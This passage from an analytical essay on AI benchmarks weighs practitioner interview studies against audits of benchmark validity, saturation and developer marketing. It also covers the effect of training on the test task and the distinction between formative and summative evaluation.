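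This supports the 2024 finding that people want tests close to their own work. The drawback is that two newsrooms with different versions of the cookbook can't easily compare results, and neither has much leverage over a developer. Participants may have picked up some of their criticisms from the overview of benchmark research that opened the workshop.

### How much the agreement is worth

The studies asked different questions of different people, so their agreement is unlikely to come from the wording of one interview guide. They found those people in similar ways, however:

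| Study | Who took part | How the researchers found them |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 18 interviewees, 61 survey respondents | Emails, social media, referrals |
| Nahar and colleagues | 26 interviewees, 332 survey respondents | Company channels, referrals, mass email |
| Van der Maden and colleagues | 19 interviewees | Professional networks, social media, conferences |
| Pan and colleagues | 20 case studies, 306 survey respondents | Professional networks, referrals, events, social media |
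| Sadeghi and colleagues | 8 interviewees | One university department, referrals |
| Li, Tang and colleagues | 5 interviewees | Professional networks, social media |
| Li, Hagar and colleagues | 23 workshop participants | Invitations to people the team had identified |

*Evaluation Cards* (2026) also recruited its 12 interviewees through its authors' networks, though they include people who run evaluations at government agencies. Like the Stanford sample, this one probably favours people who have thought about evaluation more than most. An engineer who simply picks the top model on a leaderboard has little reason to accept an interview invitation. So these studies would probably report widespread dissatisfaction with benchmarks even if most users were fairly happy with them.

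The small samples matter most for claims that nobody does something. If 15 per cent of all product teams ran comprehensive benchmark suites, a random sample of 19 would still include none of them about one time in twenty, and these samples weren't random. Pan and colleagues, who had far more data, also advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common a practice is. The studies are better evidence that a practice exists, such as teams collecting scores they can't act on.

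Like the Stanford study, these studies rely on self-reports. The note-takers at the journalism workshop observed people talking about their work, not doing it. Self-reports are a particular problem for the finding that researchers rely on their peers. Someone may choose a model because a colleague praised it, without knowing that the colleague found it on a leaderboard. In an interview, they would mention only the colleague's recommendation. Usage records could help by showing whether teams tend to switch models soon after a ranking changes.

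## What audits and tests of benchmarks show about the same complaints

Researchers can check many of the practitioners' complaints by examining the benchmarks and scores directly. Their audits and tests support most of the complaints. They also raise doubts about using benchmarks to compare models, the one use that nearly every interviewee endorsed.

The complaints were already familiar in 2024. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025) collected about 110 critical studies from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and sorted their criticisms into nine groups, including weak construct validity, gaming, saturation and commercial motives. Some of the Stanford interviewees had probably read a few of these studies, so the interviews aren't fully independent of the literature. The reviewers started with the critique by Raji and colleagues and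 followed citations to find papers mainly about the faults of benchmarks, so the review is a good guide to what can go wrong but doesn't measure how often it does.

*BetterBench* (2024), an early audit that Hardy, Reuel and Kochenderfer had worked on, covered 24 benchmarks, far fewer than later audits. According to Eriksson and colleagues, only four of the 24 came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten used repeated runs or reported statistical significance.

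### What developers put in their announcements

Baack and colleagues went through the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. They found 231 different benchmarks, of which 63.2 per cent appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5 per cent in only one release.

Each of 146 benchmarks appeared in only one developer's marketing, so buyers can't use the announcements to compare that developer's score with a rival's on the same test. Of these, 89 appeared in only one release, so buyers also can't see whether the developer's next model did better. The other 57 appeared in several releases by the same developer and might show progress, although some of those releases may have been variants of one model.

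These percentages make comparison look harder than it is, because a benchmark that appeared once counts as much as one that appeared dozens of times. About three-quarters of the announcements featured at least one of the five most popular tests of general knowledge and reasoning. The most popular benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8 per cent. A buyer can therefore often find a test that two models share, but it will probably lean towards mathematics and science, which is little help to the law firm in I-9's example.

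Even when developers use the same benchmark, they may describe it as testing different things. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of coding, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it described it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral also called it a test of reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

I-7's complaint that some benchmark questions are wrong also has support. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular set of very hard academic questions, had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60 per cent of the benchmark's mentions in the 2025 announcements came after that report, so developers evidently didn't see the errors as a reason to stop advertising their scores.

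Audits can't show how people decide, including whether those scores persuaded any customers. Buyers may ignore a flawed benchmark or read too much into a sound one. To find out how benchmarks affect their choices, researchers need interviews, observation or records of what people chose. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark for safety or bias in the announcements, but they left out model cards, the technical documents in which developers often report more tests. Developers may therefore have had safety or bias results that they didn't advertise.

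### Unclear goals

The largest audit supports the complaint that benchmarks often have unclear goals. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. A team of 29 experts recorded what ability each benchmark was supposed to measure, which tasks and scoring rule it used, and what evidence connected the score to that ability.

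| What the paper introducing the benchmark included | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Evidence that it measures this | 53.4% |
| A comparison with human performance | 32.4% |
| A comparison with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Of the definitions counted in the first row, 47.8 per cent were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all the benchmarks had a definition that experts widely agree on. This isn't always the developer's fault. People disagree about what "harmlessness" means, for example, and a benchmark can't resolve that. But the developer can still state which meaning the test uses.

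Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query from a plain-language request. Bean and colleagues use the AIME to show how a less realistic test can mislead. Students sit it without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable. A model's score on those problems may not predict how well it handles the larger numbers in an engineer's spreadsheet.

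The last row matters most for comparing models. Suppose that one model scores 80 per cent and another 83 per cent on 500 questions. The standard error of a score, which is the typical size of the chance variation in it, is

SE = √(s(1 − s) / n)

where s is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. This comes to about 1.8 points for the first model and 1.7 for the second. The standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, so a lead of nearly 5 points could be chance by the usual 95 per cent standard. A lead of 3 points is well within that. Comparing the models question by question usually reduces the uncertainty, but most benchmark papers don't report any.

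The audit's exact percentages are somewhat unreliable, because when two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The audit also gives equal weight to famous benchmarks and ones that hardly anyone uses, and it omits tests that companies release outside conferences. It is better evidence about how researchers design benchmarks than about the particular benchmarks the Stanford interviewees had in mind.

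### How many benchmarks still separate the best models

Akhtar and colleagues studied saturation in 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one they took the scores of the five best models on a public leaderboard and calculated an index:

S = exp(−R²), where R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

Here s₁ and s₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the standard error of the gap between them. If the two models tie, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows relative to SE, the index falls towards 0. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had an index of at least 0.7, which the study counts as high saturation, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

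The result depends heavily on how the team estimated the noise. They used the square root of the number of questions in a benchmark, because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would have looked far more precise than the rest. For example, the best model might score 90 per cent on a test with 10,000 questions, and the fifth-best 88 per cent. The index is about 0.8, or high saturation, if the test is treated as having 100 questions, but practically zero if all 10,000 are counted, which would mean that the benchmark separates the models very well.

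When Akhtar and colleagues repeated their analysis with the full number of questions, only 18.3 per cent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category. The ranking of benchmarks by saturation changed much less. Using the full number can only lower the index, so the count of 29 would fall or stay the same. But the count is also kept low by the strict cut-off of 0.7. To reach it, the gap has to be smaller than about 0.6 standard errors, while a conventional test would treat any gap below 1.96 standard errors as possibly due to chance. "Close to half" is therefore a reasonable but rough summary.

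The study also found less saturation in benchmarks with more questions. This partly follows from the formula, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. Writing more questions is still sound advice if the aim is to detect small differences.

More surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they warn developers not to count on keeping tests private, as I-9 did to prevent contamination. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Secrecy is also meant to prevent contamination, so it has still worked if models saturate a private test because they have become better at the task.

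A saturated benchmark no longer helps anyone choose among the leading models, but it can still be useful. A team like I-8's could run it on each new version, because a sudden drop would be a sign that something had broken.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how quickly a model can reach the top of a new benchmark. It tests models in unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules they have to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but leading models scored under 1 per cent. Within months, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave that model's score as 99.9 per cent. In the same announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation said the model had used its moves more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

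Part of that jump may come from the way OpenAI ran the test. According to MindStudio, which sells tools for building AI applications, the 99.9 per cent came from an adapted set-up that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio argues that this is reasonable if OpenAI's products do the same. The problem is that OpenAI's launch chart for GPT-6 Astra put the result beside those of older models that didn't have the same help. For someone choosing a model, a more useful test would run each one the way they would use it.

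### Training towards the test

I-8 expected developers to game any single score he gave them. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) found that a ranking can go wrong even if nobody cheats. Training on the test task differs from contamination because the model has practised the same kind of question without seeing the actual ones. For example, the developer may have included many multiple-choice exercises in its training data. This is legitimate and hard to avoid, since developers want their models to answer questions well.

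The researchers tested 56 base models, which are models that haven't yet had the further training that turns them into chatbots. They used MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. To compare older and newer models fairly, they fitted the equation

A = α·max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point at which scores start to rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same computing power. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

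The team then trained every model on the same extra material. For MMLU this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 mathematics exercises. Afterwards the newer models led by only half a point on each benchmark, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved much more, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on plenty of similar material.

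A second experiment makes it unlikely that the newer models had simply memorised the answers. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no real lead under the usual scoring, which measures the probability a model assigns to each possible answer without showing it the list of options. When the researchers turned the same questions into multiple choice, a lead of 11 to 12 points appeared. When they made the opposite change to MMLU, which is normally multiple choice, the lead nearly vanished. The lead therefore came mostly from being better at multiple choice, and not necessarily from greater knowledge.

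The extra practice also changed comparisons between developers. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2, while the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI did no better than guessing on MMLU. Afterwards, all three families performed about equally well for the computing power used to train them. This supports I-10, who used a body-weight analogy to question comparisons between models from different developers.

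Models trained with more computing power still scored higher after the practice, so a much larger model's lead over a small one was mostly real. The models are old by now, though Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found much the same in 36 chat and instruction-following models. The main difficulty is that their remedy requires further training of every model being compared, which most buyers can't do, especially with models they only rent. But buyers can be suspicious of a small lead on a test whose format has little to do with their own work.

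Leaderboards based on public votes can have the same problem. In April 2025, Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, one such leaderboard. The company had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the one it released to the public. When LMArena added the released version, that version ranked 32nd.

### Does the order hold on real work?

The best evidence for using benchmarks to compare models remains the 2019 ImageNet experiment, in which models largely kept their order on a new test of the same kind. Most practitioners need rankings that also hold on a different task, because their work differs from what the benchmark tests.

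A combined index of many benchmarks can help a buyer decide which models to try, but not always which to choose for a particular job. On the index in Epoch AI's *Models*, a page from a research group that tracks AI progress, the top OpenAI and Anthropic models of early September 2026 are nearly level, at 166 and 164. Two models with such close totals can still have different strengths, and the difference may matter a great deal for that job.

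The ranking of models can also change with the task. I-9 warned of this, and Itzhak and colleagues found it when they adapted programming problems to simulated beginners. Benchmark papers seldom help a buyer judge this risk, because fewer than a third of the papers Bean and colleagues audited compared the test with a more realistic setting.

### Koyejo's compass and certificate

Koyejo argues that people who defend benchmarks and people who attack them are usually talking about different uses. The defenders are thinking of benchmarks as a way to improve a system while building it, which Michael Scriven called formative evaluation in 1967. The critics are thinking of them as a way to judge at the end whether the system works, which he called summative evaluation.

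Koyejo adds that errors in the two uses hurt different people. A team that misreads a score during development may waste a training run, but it can recover, and it chose the risk. If a model passes a final test before it is ready, its users suffer, though they had no part in the testing. Regulators are in the hardest position. A product team that distrusts a score can run a pilot first, but a regulator often has to rely on public evidence, while companies optimise for whatever threshold the rules set.

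This is a good answer to anyone who calls benchmarks worthless because a high MMLU score doesn't prove that a model is safe to use. It explains why I-15 could find benchmarks indispensable for research while I-8 got nervous when colleagues wanted to launch a model because of a benchmark. But it doesn't give I-8 what he needed. Koyejo accepts that certificates exist in narrow fields such as aviation and medical devices, but that we mostly don't know how to build them yet for open-ended AI systems. The critics in product and policy were right about that, and the distinction clarifies their complaint but doesn't resolve it.

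The distinction also fits some practitioners better than others. A company choosing between models from different developers is making a relative comparison, but it isn't building the models, so it can't correct course in the next training run. Koyejo warns against treating a ranking as a verdict, which this company is likely to do. It needs to know that the ranking holds on its own work, and a benchmark used to guide development doesn't have to show that. The company can probably find out with the least effort by using public scores to narrow the choice to two or three models, then trying those on a sample of real tasks.
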